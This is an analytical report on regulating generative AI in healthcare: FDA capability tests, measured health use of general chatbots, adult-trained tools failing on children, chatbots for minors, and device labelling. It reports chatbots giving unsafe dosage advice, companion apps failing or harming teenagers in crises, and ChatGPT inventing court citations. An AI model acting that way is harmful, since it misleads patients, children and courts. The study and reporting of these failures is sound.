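The U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports using the two axes to plan tests and manage risks, but not as a new classification that would decide which approval route a device must take. It also wants objective criteria for placing a device on the grid, with worked examples. Without them, two companies could describe similar products differently, and a small difference in wording could bring a much heavier burden. Companies would then design their products around the lines on the grid instead of the risks.

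The Chamber opposes treating functions for patients as automatically riskier than functions for doctors. A tool that collects questions for a patient's next appointment is much safer than one that tells the patient to change a dose today. This is a fair point, but a patient at home is still less likely than a doctor to notice a wrong answer.

The Chamber's main objection to the capability view is to the word "competency", because it fears that a competency test would suggest a general, human-like ability that the device doesn't have. It would prefer to test specific tasks under a defined intended use, such as gathering information from a patient or recognising when a case is urgent. These tasks closely resemble several of FDA's ten elements, so the tests might look much the same. But the Chamber would take a good result to show that the device can do the task its maker declared, while a supporter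 of licensing hopes that it also shows something about undeclared tasks.

Stakeholders had disagreed about the need for new rules well before this consultation. *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reported that AdvaMed, which represents device companies, considered FDA's existing powers sufficient, while the American College of Radiology wanted the agency to update its pathways.

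### The old question returns

FDA borrows the methods of a capability test but would apply them only to medical devices. The agency writes in the discussion paper that it "does not regulate GenAI as such; it regulates medical devices." Current law requires this limit. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that FDA has authority only over software functions that meet the statutory definition of a device, which depends on intended use.

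Purpose therefore matters before any test begins, and again when FDA selects the elements to test. Covington notes that FDA does not say in the discussion paper which generative functions are devices, or how positions on the grid correspond to Classes I, II and III. The maker of a general chatbot can still argue that it has declared no medical use and so need not do any tests for FDA.

The agency would also test "the final user-facing device", with its instructions and guardrails, not just the model. This makes sense, because a model that recognises a dangerous fever could still miss one in a product that truncates long messages. But it loses much of the capability view's appeal, because testers must find a model's weakness again in each device that uses the model, and nobody looks for it in products that aren't devices.

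The existing approach can work for narrow products. Innolitics reports that in December 2025 FDA cleared UpDoc, in which a language model handles the conversation and a fixed protocol determines the result, under a clinician's supervision. MedTech Dive reported after the August paper that no device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way. The two reports may be consistent, since a cleared product need not be on sale and UpDoc's medical decisions don't come from the generative part. UpDoc's clearance is weak evidence of how FDA would treat a chatbot that answers anything, because UpDoc relies on a fixed protocol.

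Even for devices, some of the ideas may go beyond FDA's powers, a question the agency expressly leaves open. Lenz thinks the tests before sale fit existing law but the controls after sale may need new authority. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) calls the need for legislation an unanswered question. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some legal experts question the agency's authority over devices that can do a doctor's work, and fear confusion among regulators. States license doctors, so a licence for an AI product that diagnoses and prescribes could cause a dispute over who should issue it.

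Congress could remove the dependence on purpose by extending the tests to any product that can give medical advice, which would include nearly every general chatbot. BSA's complaint about the Commission's draft guidelines, that classification would depend on what a system can do, would then be correct. Many makers would probably respond by making their chatbots refuse medical questions.

A more modest law could require the makers of widely used chatbots to run a common set of medical safety tests and publish the results, without requiring the chatbots to be authorised as medical devices. A clinic could then find out that a chatbot was weak before using it, although the law wouldn't make a weak chatbot safe.

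### A competence test for the clinic's chatbot

A competence test would suit the children's clinic well. The clinic's sample of 200 old messages would probably include none about a dangerously ill newborn, but a benchmark could consist of 200 messages about newborns with fevers. Shadow deployment could then show how the chatbot performs with real messages. The nurse would keep working through them in order of arrival while the company recorded the ranking the chatbot would have produced.

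The ranking would probably count on FDA's grid as information that directs an action, because it sets the order in which the nurse reads messages. A mistake could have severe consequences. FDA would therefore have reason to ask for strong evidence, and it would penalise a chatbot that marked every message as urgent, since the nurse would be no better off than before.

But the company has declared no medical use. Unless FDA finds one in the chatbot's marketing or design, the chatbot isn't a device and nobody has to run these tests. In Europe, the model's provider would have to document the model and, if it were powerful enough, evaluate it for systemic risks. That evaluation probably wouldn't cover parents' messages to a clinic. The clinic couldn't demand the technical information that companies building their own systems can get under Article 53, because it has only pasted messages into another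 company's system.

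## What people actually use general-purpose AI for

The FDA's competence tests would not apply to a general chatbot whose maker declares no medical use, even if people use it for medicine every day. In January 2026, OpenAI said that more than 230 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health and wellness. It disclaimed diagnosis and treatment in the same announcement.

### Company figures

OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026), published the same month, estimated that more than 5% of all ChatGPT messages are about healthcare. One in four of ChatGPT's more than 800 million regular users sent such a message each week, and more than 40 million people did so every day. By July, OpenAI put the weekly number at more than 300 million people. Five weeks earlier, OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) still used the figure of 230 million, so the rise probably built up over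 several months.

*Health Check*, by Tolmachev, Costa-Gomes and Sounderajah, reports that Microsoft handles more than 50 million health questions a day across its Bing search engine and its chatbot, Copilot. The company says Copilot is not intended to diagnose, treat or prevent disease.

These totals don't separate questions about recipes from questions about chest pain. OpenAI's examples of health questions range from understanding a lab result to building a healthier routine, and a person who asks about either counts once in the weekly figure. The company also had a reason to publish large numbers. In the January report, it urged FDA to create a clearer route to market for consumer AI medical devices and argued that testing such a device on every disease is neither feasible nor necessary.

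Some of the figures mean little without a comparison. OpenAI reports that seven in ten health conversations in the United States happen outside clinic hours, which it defines as 8am to 5pm, and takes this as a sign that people want information when clinics are closed. But 73% of the week falls outside those hours if only weekdays count as clinic days, and 62.5% does if weekends count too. People sleep through much of that time, so the figure may reflect a real preference for evenings, but OpenAI would have to compare it with conversations on other subjects to show this.

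Among people with early access to ChatGPT Health, more than 70% of health conversations took place outside the dedicated health space. For example, someone planning dinner would mention a food allergy without going to that space first. A declared use that covered only the dedicated space would have missed most health conversations, even among people who had access to it.

### Conversation logs

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) used automated classifiers to categorize a sample of conversations. The sample contained 1.58 million messages that logged-in adults wrote on consumer accounts between May 2024 and July 2025, according to *What ChatGPT Users Want*, a summary of the study. Practical guidance, seeking information and writing accounted for nearly 80% of conversations. Use outside work grew from 53% to more than 70% of the total. The classifiers put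 health in the same category as fitness, beauty and self-care, so the study can't show how many people were ill.

*How people use Copilot for Health* (Costa-Gomes, Tolmachev and colleagues, 2026), a study by Microsoft researchers, used finer categories. It sampled more than 500,000 health conversations from January 2026. Software removed personal details, a language model summarised each conversation, and a classifier assigned the conversation one of twelve intents that Microsoft clinicians had devised.

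In *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) applied the same categories to a very different sample. They paid 1,252 ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan to donate their complete histories. Of the 202,590 conversations, 15,555 (7.7%) were about health, ranging from 5.4% in Pakistan to 11.6% in Brazil. This is broadly in line with OpenAI's "more than 5%", although OpenAI counts messages, not conversations.

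| Intent | Share of Copilot health conversations | Share of ChatGPT health conversations in the four countries |
|---|---|---|
| General health information | 40.7% | 28.3–48.9% |
| Symptoms and test results | 10.9% | 15.1–17.6% |
| Conditions, medicines and continuing care | 8.0% | 12.1–15.7% |
| Fitness and lifestyle | 9.0% | 16.8% in India, 17.6% in Pakistan |
| Emotional wellbeing | 3.9% | 1.8–17.2% |

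Questions about symptoms, test results, conditions and medicines make up nearly a fifth of the Copilot sample and roughly a third of the donated one. The Copilot share is probably too low, because the classifier put ambiguous questions in the general category. For example, a question about the side effects of metformin, a diabetes drug, could come from a student or from someone taking it.

About a third of Copilot's symptom conversations were about new or unexpected symptoms. Another 6.8% were about the health and development of infants and children, or about 0.7% of all health conversations. In one in seven conversations about symptoms or conditions, the user was asking on behalf of someone else, such as a child or an ageing parent. OpenAI estimates that Americans sent ChatGPT over 40 million messages a week about another person's healthcare in October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI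 brings free ChatGPT workshops to caregivers in five US cities* (2026). OpenAI did not explain how it identified those messages, and the estimate doesn't show how many people sent them, since one person can send dozens.

Some health conversations don't involve a patient. *What's Up, Doc?* (2025), an academic study of health chats, has separate categories for essay-writing and multiple-choice questions. In the Copilot sample, research and academic support made up 11.6% of health conversations, slightly more than conversations about symptoms.

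Roy Chowdhury and Garimella also had a language model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, score the safety of each answer on a seven-point scale. They counted a conversation as high-risk if its worst answer scored 3 ("somewhat unsafe") or lower. Between 20.6% and 26.3% of health conversations were high-risk, depending on the country. For questions about symptoms and conditions, the range was 33% to 48%. One of the researchers read 128 of the high-risk conversations and found a concrete failing in each, such as unsafe advice on dosage. But a model assigned the scores, not a clinician, and they measure risk rather than injury. People who sell their chat histories on a crowdsourcing site also may not be typical users.

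Logs also don't record what users do after they close the app. Costa-Gomes and colleagues acknowledge that they "observe queries but not outcomes". For example, a mother may read that her child can wait until morning but drive to the hospital anyway.

### How a small share becomes a large number

A rough calculation shows why a rare kind of question still matters at this scale. It starts with OpenAI's figure of 300 million people a week and adds two assumptions, neither of which comes from a study:

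- **Assumed share of risky questions:** one person in a thousand asks something in a given week where a wrong answer could delay urgent care. That is 300,000,000 × 0.001 = 300,000 people.
- **Assumed error rate:** the chatbot wrongly reassures 5% of them. That is 300,000 × 0.05 = 15,000 people a week, or 780,000 cases over a year at the same rate.

Both assumptions scale the result directly. If one person in a hundred asks such a question, the weekly number rises to 150,000.

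Not all of these 15,000 cases would lead to injury, because some people would ignore the answer and others would have waited even without a chatbot. The other 285,000 would not have received false reassurance, and some might have gone to hospital sooner because of what they read.

Questions this rare are also hard to study. If one in a thousand health conversations were of this kind, the Copilot sample would contain about 500 of them, but the donated histories from four countries would contain only about 16 in total.

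### Surveys of the public and of clinicians

OpenAI surveyed ChatGPT users, according to Axios' *40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health care* (2026), and reports that three in five US adults used AI tools for their health in the previous three months. That sample can't represent US adults in general. In a survey by the digital health firm Rock Health, 32% of US adults had used an AI chatbot for health information, double the share a year earlier, according to the firm's newsletter *Doctor Who?*.

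Most people who use AI for health information seem to use general-purpose products. EMARKETER's *OpenAI’s broader ‘Health in ChatGPT’ rollout tests consumer trust in AI* reports a January 2026 survey in which 84% of Americans who did so used ChatGPT and 49% used Gemini.

Surveys of clinicians seldom isolate general chatbots. The American Medical Association found that 66% of US physicians used AI for at least one task in 2024, up from 38% in 2023. Only 12% used it to help with diagnosis, barely more than the year before. OpenAI cites the association's 2026 figure of more than four in five physicians using AI. As The Independent points out, the association's survey was not limited to chatbots, so a doctor whose hospital supplies a specialised transcription tool would count as a user.

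A survey by Wolters Kluwer, which sells information services to hospitals, comes closer. It found that 46% of US nurses and 41% of US pharmacists used generative AI at work at least once a week, but some of them may have used products whose makers declare a medical purpose.

All of these surveys depend on people remembering how they used AI and reporting it honestly. People may forget asking a two-minute question about a rash, and a nurse who pastes patients' notes into a personal account has good reason not to mention it.

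*How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (OpenAI, 2026), which draws on the company's logs, lists health-related documentation among the fastest-growing work tasks on ChatGPT's consumer plans. The data exclude the enterprise products that a hospital would normally buy, so some healthcare staff are probably using the general product. This evidence is indirect, because the category could also include documents written by people outside healthcare, such as insurance clerks, and OpenAI does not say how large the category is.

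### Hiring, marking and legal filings

There is much less evidence about sensitive uses outside medicine. In the 2025 ChatGPT study, writing was the main use at work, and tutoring and teaching made up about a tenth of all messages. These categories are too broad to show the uses that regulators care about, since a recruiter's rejection letter counts as writing and a teacher's comments on an essay might too.

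People are more than twice as likely at work as outside it to have ChatGPT complete a task or create something, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026). Ranking job applicants would be such a task, but it would most likely be done through a company's business account, and the public data exclude those accounts. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) runs to September 2026 and covers only consumer plans. Microsoft's researchers excluded enterprise, educational and commercial accounts. The children's clinic that ranks parents' messages would therefore be missing from both datasets if it subscribed as a business.

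Lawyers' use of chatbots is easier to see than employers' use of them in hiring, because lawyers' mistakes can end up in public records. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had invented. The other side noticed because it couldn't find the decisions. A rejected job applicant has no comparable document to check, so the small number of known hiring cases is weak evidence of how often employers use chatbots this way.

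Even with complete logs, researchers could not tell how often people break a maker's rules. OpenAI's usage policy restricts tools that give others tailored advice in licensed fields without a professional's involvement. A lawyer who drafts a brief with ChatGPT is such a professional, so the lawyers in *Mata* could have complied with that rule and still misled the court. When a policy requires a person to review the output, the review usually happens outside the chat, so the log is the same whether or not anyone did it.

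### What the figures mean for the four views

The figures suggest that undeclared medical use is routine, which counts against the view that the maker's declaration should decide a product's intended use. Supporters of that view can answer that the largest category in both health samples is general information, which people also get from search engines and library books. But that answer doesn't cover the substantial minority who describe their own symptoms or ask about their own test results.

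Makers know about this use. OpenAI uses automated monitors to check billions of health messages a week for factual errors, and reported in June that the share of responses with a flagged error had fallen by 71% in two months, though it did not publish the share itself. But a maker can know about a use without intending it, as a company that makes kitchen scales may know that people weigh parcels on them. How much a maker's knowledge matters in law depends partly on whether a regulator has authorised the product.

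For people who would infer a product's purpose from its design, OpenAI's response to medical use matters more than the number of users. Physicians have reviewed more than 700,000 example responses for the company. In other tests it ran, panels of physicians rated its model's answers higher than answers written by other physicians. Medical use is hard to call incidental once a company has measured its product against doctors. But a company that knew people were asking about chest pain and did nothing to improve the answers would deserve more blame, and a regulator that treated safety work as proof of a medical purpose would discourage that work. The connection to medical records is better evidence of a medical purpose, because a company can make its answers safer without connecting to records.

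Most of the use that researchers have measured comes from individuals, and more than 70% of ChatGPT use in the 2025 study was outside work. These people usually bear the consequences of a wrong answer already, unless they are asking on behalf of a child or another dependant. The view that whoever changes a product's use should be responsible for it therefore fits a hospital or a personnel department better than it fits most users.

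These figures support the capability view most, since no short list of purposes could cover what people ask. Examiners could also make competence tests more realistic by using the logs to see how patients phrase their questions and what they leave out. But they would still have to add emergencies, which are probably rare in the logs.

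## People the product was not designed or tested for

Even when a product is used for its intended task, it can fail on people who differ from those its maker tested it on. For example, software that looks for enlarged hearts on adults' chest X-rays can also examine a newborn's X-ray, but a healthy newborn's heart takes up more of the chest than a healthy adult's. *Diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence approved for adults* (Shin, Son and colleagues, 2022) puts the upper limit of normal at 60% of the chest's width for newborns and 50% for adults, so software that applies the adult limit will report enlarged hearts in healthy babies.

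Language and behaviour matter more for a chatbot, because it often has only the user's words. A nurse might report a "febrile neonate, feeding poorly", while a parent might write that the baby feels warm and isn't interested in her bottle. A model that recognises the emergency in the nurse's message may miss it in the parent's.

The results can also be misleading when the condition is rarer in the new group, even if the product recognises it just as well.

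### Why rarer conditions make alarms less reliable

A test's sensitivity is the share of people with a condition whom it correctly flags, and its specificity is the share of people without the condition whom it correctly clears. Suppose a chatbot that flags urgent messages scores 90% on both. Its maker tested it on messages to an emergency department, 20% of which were urgent, but a children's clinic uses it on an inbox where only 2% are.

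| Per 1,000 messages | Emergency department | Children's clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent messages | 200 | 20 |
| Urgent messages flagged | 180 | 18 |
| Other messages flagged by mistake | 80 | 98 |
| Share of flags that are right | 180 ÷ 260 = 69% | 18 ÷ 116 = 16% |
| Urgent messages missed | 20 | 2 |

The general formula for the share of flags that are right is:

(sensitivity × rate) ÷ [sensitivity × rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − rate)]

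Here "rate" means the share of messages that are urgent. At the clinic, more than four in five flags would be false alarms, and the nurse might start to ignore them. But unflagged messages would be safer to leave there, because only 2 of 884 would be urgent, compared with 20 of 740 at the emergency department.

Shin and colleagues tested a chest X-ray tool from the Korean company Lunit on 2,273 children's X-rays, although the tool was approved only for adults. It correctly flagged 18 of the 20 X-rays that showed an enlarged heart (90% sensitivity), but it also wrongly flagged about 136 of the others (94% specificity), so only 11.7% of its alarms were correct. Children's anatomy probably caused some of the mistakes, but enlarged hearts were so rare in this group that even with 99% specificity, more than half the alarms would have been false.

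### What device labelling says about children

FDA sometimes treats the patient population as part of a device's intended use. However, its *Generative Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025) separates the intended use, which is the device's function, from the "indications for use", which are the patients and conditions the device is for. A maker can describe the function precisely and say very little about the patients.

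*FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications* (Zapotoczny, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) examined all 952 entries in FDA's list of AI devices as of November 2024. Of the 948 with a statement of indications, 565 (59.6%) did not mention age. Only 42 (4.4%) had labelling specifically for patients under 18, and five of those were exclusively for children. Another 102 had general wording such as "all ages", and none of these listed a registered clinical trial that might show whether the maker had tested the device on children.

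An earlier audit by Brewster, Nagy and colleagues (2024), *US FDA Approval of Pediatric Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices*, found a higher share, counting 149 of 876 devices (17%) as authorised for children. The difference probably comes from devices with general labels, because adding them to Zapotoczny and colleagues' 42 devices gives about 15%.

The earlier audit found that, of the 149 devices labelled for children, 28 had reported test data that included children and 22 had reported data from adults only. For the other 99, the documents were unclear about whether the testing included children. Labelling that covers children is therefore weak evidence that anyone tested the device on them. Another 12 devices had reported testing on children but were not labelled for them.

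For devices, the FDA counts anyone under 22 as a paediatric patient, which overstates how many devices are intended for children. Zapotoczny and colleagues found 116 devices whose indications included people under 22, but 74 of them were only for people aged 18 and over.

When the labelling doesn't mention age, it's unclear whether using the device on a child is off-label. A hospital can't tell whether the maker considered children and was satisfied or never thought about them. This is a problem for anyone who wants the maker's declaration to decide responsibility, because most makers of AI devices have declared nothing about age. FDA's general labelling regulations for devices don't require them to. Baylor College of Medicine's *Beyond the label* (2026) proposes requiring manufacturers to state whether a device is intended for children and whether they validated it on any.

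### Adult software on children's scans

*Performance of adult-trained artificial intelligence models in paediatric imaging* (Laborie, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 20 studies that applied adult software to children without adapting it. The studies included between 30 and 7,357 children each, and 18 reported worse performance. The table gives some of the results. AUC (area under the curve) measures how well a tool separates patients with a condition from those without it. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

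| Task | Size of children's sample | Result in adults | Result in children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia on chest X-rays | Up to 5,856 images | AUC 0.95 | AUC 0.82 |
| Eight kinds of abnormality on chest X-rays | 2,273 images | 97–99% accuracy, according to the maker | 87.5% accuracy |
| Spinal fractures on X-rays | 250 children | Up to 94% sensitivity | 18% sensitivity |
| Cancerous thyroid nodules on ultrasound | 150 children | AUC 0.92–0.94 | AUC 0.91–0.93 |

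The thyroid software is one of the two exceptions. The other is software that outlines organs in the head and neck for radiotherapy. It did about as well on children as on adults when patients lay in a standard position.

The tool that works better in adults may not be the one that works better in children. One study in the review compared two programs that look for lung nodules on CT scans. In adults, MONAI found 95.5% of nodules and FlyerScan found 83.9%, but in children MONAI found 53.1% and FlyerScan found 68.4%. The researchers thought both programs did worse in children because the children's nodules were, on average, half the size of the adults'.

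The tool's accuracy also varied with age among children. When Shin and colleagues excluded enlarged hearts, children aged two or under accounted for 81.5% of the wrong results. Without those children, accuracy rose to 96.9%, close to the maker's figure for adults. In *Deep learning for pediatric chest x-ray diagnosis*, Agarwal, Rau and colleagues (2025) tested a later version of the tool on 958 children aged 2 to 14. It was right for 89.7% of those aged seven or over and 78% of the younger children. The research team's affiliations included Lunit, the tool's maker, but the paper states that the company had no part in the design or analysis.

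Agarwal and colleagues also tried raising the software's threshold for reporting an abnormality from 15 to 44.5 out of 100. False alarms fell from 134 to about 58, but the software missed disease in 40 children instead of 25. A hospital could make this change in an afternoon, but it would need data from children to choose the threshold and a reason to accept the extra missed cases.

Retraining can help where a new threshold is not enough. *Optimising computer aided detection to identify intra-thoracic tuberculosis on chest x-ray* tested adult tuberculosis software on 80 X-rays of South African children. Retraining the software on other children's X-rays raised its AUC from 0.58, barely better than chance, to 0.72. Tuberculosis often looks different in children, who tend to have swollen lymph nodes rather than the lung cavities seen in adults. The World Health Organization (WHO) recommends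 such software only for people aged 15 and over because the evidence in children is insufficient, according to *Artificial Intelligence for Tuberculosis Screening and Detection*.

Developers have little data for this kind of retraining. *Lack of children in public medical imaging data* (Hua, Heller and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 181 public datasets. Of the about 489,000 patients whose ages could be determined, just under 1% were children. Doctors also try to limit children's exposure to radiation, so fewer scans exist to collect. A hospital that takes responsibility for using a tool designed for adults on children may be unable to get enough data to test it properly.

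### Chatbots across languages, education and age

General chatbots have no equivalent of an adults-only indication, but researchers have begun to test them on different groups. *HealMed* (2026) tested 14 models on the multiple-choice and reasoning questions from a set of 1,000 medical test items, after doctors had checked the translations into eight languages. The five proprietary models, among them GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8, got 79% to 84% right in Thai, Swahili and Zulu, only 1.9 to 5.5 percentage points lower than in English and five other widely used languages. None of the open or medically specialised models exceeded 60% in the three less-resourced languages.

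An overall score can hide such gaps. Two open models, Qwen2.5-72B and Gemma-3-27B, both averaged about 65% across the nine languages, but Qwen's score fell by 26.8 points in the less-resourced languages and Gemma's by 9.7. A company that built a low-cost health chatbot on Qwen after seeing its average would find that it performed much worse in Zulu. The strongest models' results are reassuring, but they come from exam questions, which are usually clearer than patients' messages.

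*MedRoundsQA* (Mohamed, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) examined how a patient's background affects diagnosis by a language model, using 1,387 cases. One model played the patient and another played the doctor. The researchers kept the medical facts the same but changed the patient's education, mood, occupation and command of the language. Diagnoses were 7 to 8 percentage points more accurate for the most educated patients than for the least educated. Accuracy fell even more when the doctor model had to ask for the facts. GPT-4o, an older model, was right in 67% of cases when it received the whole record and 32% when it had to question the patient. Real patients may be easier or harder to understand than simulated ones, and newer models may ask better questions.

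Dialect can have a similar effect. *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025) found that models did worse on questions in non-standard English, and traced part of the gap to particular grammatical constructions. The paper suggests that its results understate the gap, because it used software to alter standard English and models may struggle more with dialect that people write themselves.

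How well a model answers a child's question depends heavily on whether it is told that a child is asking. In *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI*, Arif, Borah and Mihalcea (2026) wrote 500 questions typical of children aged 7 to 11, such as whether it is okay to lie to make someone happy, and put them to 13 models. Another language model scored the answers out of five for safety, support and suitability for the child's age. When nothing indicated that a child was asking, the models' average scores ranged from 2.7 to 3.3. When the researchers included the user's age range, every model scored above 3.8 and the best reached 4.98.

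The models may still be able to talk to children despite their low scores, since a detailed answer may be right for the adult the model assumes is asking. The scores do show how much a chatbot's maker could gain from knowing a user's age. But knowing that the user is a child doesn't always make it clear which adult could help. In a separate check of 65 answers to questions where a relative might be harming the child, about a quarter told the child to go to a parent or relative, without qualification.

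### Minors on general chatbots and companion apps

*Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns* (Brewster, Zahedivash and colleagues, 2025) examined 25 popular chatbots: ten general assistants and fifteen companion apps, which offer a simulated friend or partner. Thirteen of the chatbots set a minimum age of 18 and ten set it at 13. Only nine had any age check, including those that just asked users to type in a date of birth.

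The ages users declare don't show how many minors use the products. The large 2025 study of ChatGPT conversations doesn't show this either, because it covered adult accounts, and a 12-year-old who entered a false date of birth could have been counted as an adult.

One of the researchers then posed as a teenager in three emergencies, involving suicidal thoughts, sexual assault and drug use. Paediatricians judged 83% of the general assistants' responses appropriate, but only 22% of the companion apps'. The general assistants recognised the need for outside help in 90% of conversations, compared with 40% for the companion apps. Nine of the fifteen companion apps declared a minimum age of 18, so their makers could say they had never offered the product to teenagers, but that is a poor defence if they don't check users' ages.

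Newer chatbots respond much better when a young person states a suicidal intention directly, according to the review *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*. But teenagers often hint, or reveal their distress over several conversations. In one test the review describes, a campaign group posed as a 13-year-old and received harmful content 44% of the time.

A young person who uses one of these products as a therapist is using it outside any authorised medical purpose. As of November 2025, the FDA had authorised more than 1,200 AI devices but none for mental health.

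Some legal duties depend on whether a company knows that a user is a child, and others on whether children are likely to use the product. The US Children's Online Privacy Protection Act covers online services directed at children under 13, and other services whose operators actually know they are collecting data from a child under 13. The UK's Online Safety Act places duties on certain search and user-to-user services that children are likely to access, and a service can't avoid these duties just by setting a minimum age in its terms. Neither law covers every risk from a chatbot.

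A rule that applies only when a company knows a user is a child gives the company a reason not to ask about age, although the child-safety tests suggest that age is some of the most useful information a model can have. Applying the rule whenever children are likely to use the product removes that incentive, but it may lead companies to demand proof of age from adults as well.

US states have also passed laws specifically on companion chatbots. *U.S. legal risks for use of chatbots in health care*, an overview by the law firm Hogan Lovells, describes requirements to have a protocol for suicidal users and to disclose that the chatbot isn't human. In January 2026, Kentucky's attorney general brought the first enforcement action against a major companion provider, alleging among other things that its chatbots gave minors mental health advice without a professional degree. *When Compliance Is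 Not Safety* (Zavaleta-Monestel, Arguedas-Chacón and colleagues, 2026) argues that a company can meet disclosure and protocol requirements and its chatbot can still fail a teenager in a crisis, a reasonable worry given the low scores of many companion apps.

### Risk scores at sentencing

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court reviewed a sentence in which the judge had referred to the defendant's score from COMPAS, software that estimates how likely people are to reoffend. Its developers had built it to help corrections staff decide on treatment, supervision and parole. The court allowed judges to consider the scores if they did not determine the sentence. It also required a warning that the tool was not developed for sentencing and that nobody had yet completed a study validating it on Wisconsin's population.

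Erin Collins (2018), in *Punishing Risk*, calls the use of risk scores in sentencing "off-label". "Undeclared use" would be more exact, since no regulator authorises these scores. Collins points out that the tools' creators explicitly warned that they had not designed them for deciding whether or how long to imprison someone. The American Law Institute, an influential body of lawyers and judges, nevertheless endorsed them for sentencing in its model code.

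Collins accepts in Richmond Law Magazine's *Numbers game* that an off-label use isn't necessarily a bad one. Supporters of using risk scores in sentencing ask why courts should ignore an available prediction of reoffending. But a prediction can be equally accurate in probation and sentencing and still be unsuitable for one of them, because the consequences of a mistake differ. If a score wrongly marks someone as high-risk, a probation office might send them to counselling they don't need, while a judge might add a year in prison. Doctors who use a device off-label at least owe a duty to the patient, but a judge who relies on a risk score is deciding a punishment that the defendant can't decline.

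### Groups the maker could have predicted

Makers could have foreseen most of these untested groups, since children get chest X-rays, Zulu speakers fall ill, and teenagers lie about their age. WHO had identified children as a gap in the evidence on tuberculosis software. A maker may have good reasons for not testing a group, such as a lack of scans, but it can't claim that the group was unforeseeable.

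Predicting that a group will use a product is much easier than predicting how the product will fail them. Few people would have guessed which grammatical constructions cause a model to make mistakes, or that one nodule detector would outperform another on adults but do worse than it on children. The maker can find such failures by including the group in its tests, without having to predict them.

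No maker could list every unusual patient in advance. Agarwal and colleagues describe a four-year-old with a rare malformation of the blood and lymph vessels in the chest wall. Lunit's software correctly marked the area as abnormal but labelled it as fluid and lung disease, because it had no category for the malformation. Combinations of ordinary traits are also hard to cover, because most tests vary one trait at a time. A model might work well in Zulu, for people with little schooling, and for questions about newborns when each is tested separately, yet fail when a grandmother with little schooling asks about a newborn in Zulu.

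The maker of a popular chatbot should expect questions about newborns like the one at the children's clinic, because Microsoft's researchers found people asking Copilot about infants' health. The clinic's practice of ranking forty parents' messages at once is harder to foresee. But a company that had tested its chatbot only on adult cases could also have tested how it handles a newborn's fever without knowing about the clinic.

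## Whether labels, disclaimers and refusals keep use within the declared purpose

A company that has tested its chatbot only on adults can say so in the labelling or a disclaimer, train or instruct the model to refuse questions about children, or build the product so that it cannot advise on a child at all. The first option depends on the right person reading and following the warning, and the second on the model recognising that a question is about a child. The third avoids both problems because the product lacks the function.

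### What the labelling has to contain

US law requires device labelling to contain adequate directions for use. If anyone can buy the device, the directions must enable a layperson to use it safely and for its intended purposes. For a prescription device, the maker can write them for a licensed practitioner instead. In both cases the duty covers only the intended purposes. A company whose software is intended for reading adults' scans doesn't have to provide instructions for reading babies' scans, and knowing that hospitals use it on babies doesn't by itself change that.

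In January 2025, FDA published draft guidance on the directions for devices that use AI. Under the draft, the maker should disclose the AI, explain what the output means and how far the device acts on its own, and describe the data used to develop and test it, including the study sites and the mix of patients. It should report performance with confidence intervals and break it down by characteristics such as age, sex and race. It should also list every known limitation, even one too mild for a formal warning. FDA gives the example of training data that included only a few patients with a rare form of a disease, which a doctor would want to know if the software suggested that diagnosis.

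The agency also encourages makers to put important information on the screen when a user needs it, which helps a nurse on a night shift more than a manual filed in the purchasing department. Patients and caregivers count as users if they operate the device, interpret its result or base decisions on it. The maker should then write at a reading level that suits them. The parents who write to the children's clinic would not count, because only the staff see the ranking.

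All of this advice is still in draft. In early 2026 the final version was on the B-list of FDA's guidance agenda, which is for documents the agency intends to publish as resources permit. Existing labels often contain much less than the draft recommends. For example, the audits found no mention of age for most AI devices.

Article 13 of the EU AI Act will require the provider of a high-risk system to supply clear and complete instructions for use. They must cover the intended purpose, the accuracy the provider measured, the arrangements for human oversight and, where appropriate, how the system performs for the groups it is meant for. The provider must also describe known or foreseeable circumstances, including reasonably foreseeable misuse, that could endanger health, safety or fundamental rights.

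Article 26 will require organisations that receive Article 13 instructions to follow them. But a chatbot outside the high-risk class doesn't need these instructions, so the products people most often use for undeclared purposes may have the least labelling.

### The health-records rule and its repeal

For almost two years, American hospitals had a rule closer to Article 13. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) runs the federal certification programme for health-record software. From January 2025, certified software that offered a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, had to give users 31 pieces of information about that tool (Nonalgorithmic, *Who is exposed when the label comes off?*, 2026). People in the field call such a summary a model card.

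ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2025) sets out the information the developer had to provide, including the intended patients, the intended users and the tool's role in decisions, such as informing clinical management or replacing it. Under "cautioned out-of-scope use", the developer also had to describe tasks, situations or populations for which it advised against using the tool.

ONC then proposed to remove the model cards. Its summary of the proposal, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, justifies the cuts as a whole by saying that the criteria were already well established in the market, duplicated other rules or impeded innovation. In a letter about the proposal, the California Attorney General (2026) compared the model cards to a nutrition label. The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) criticised the plan for weakening oversight.

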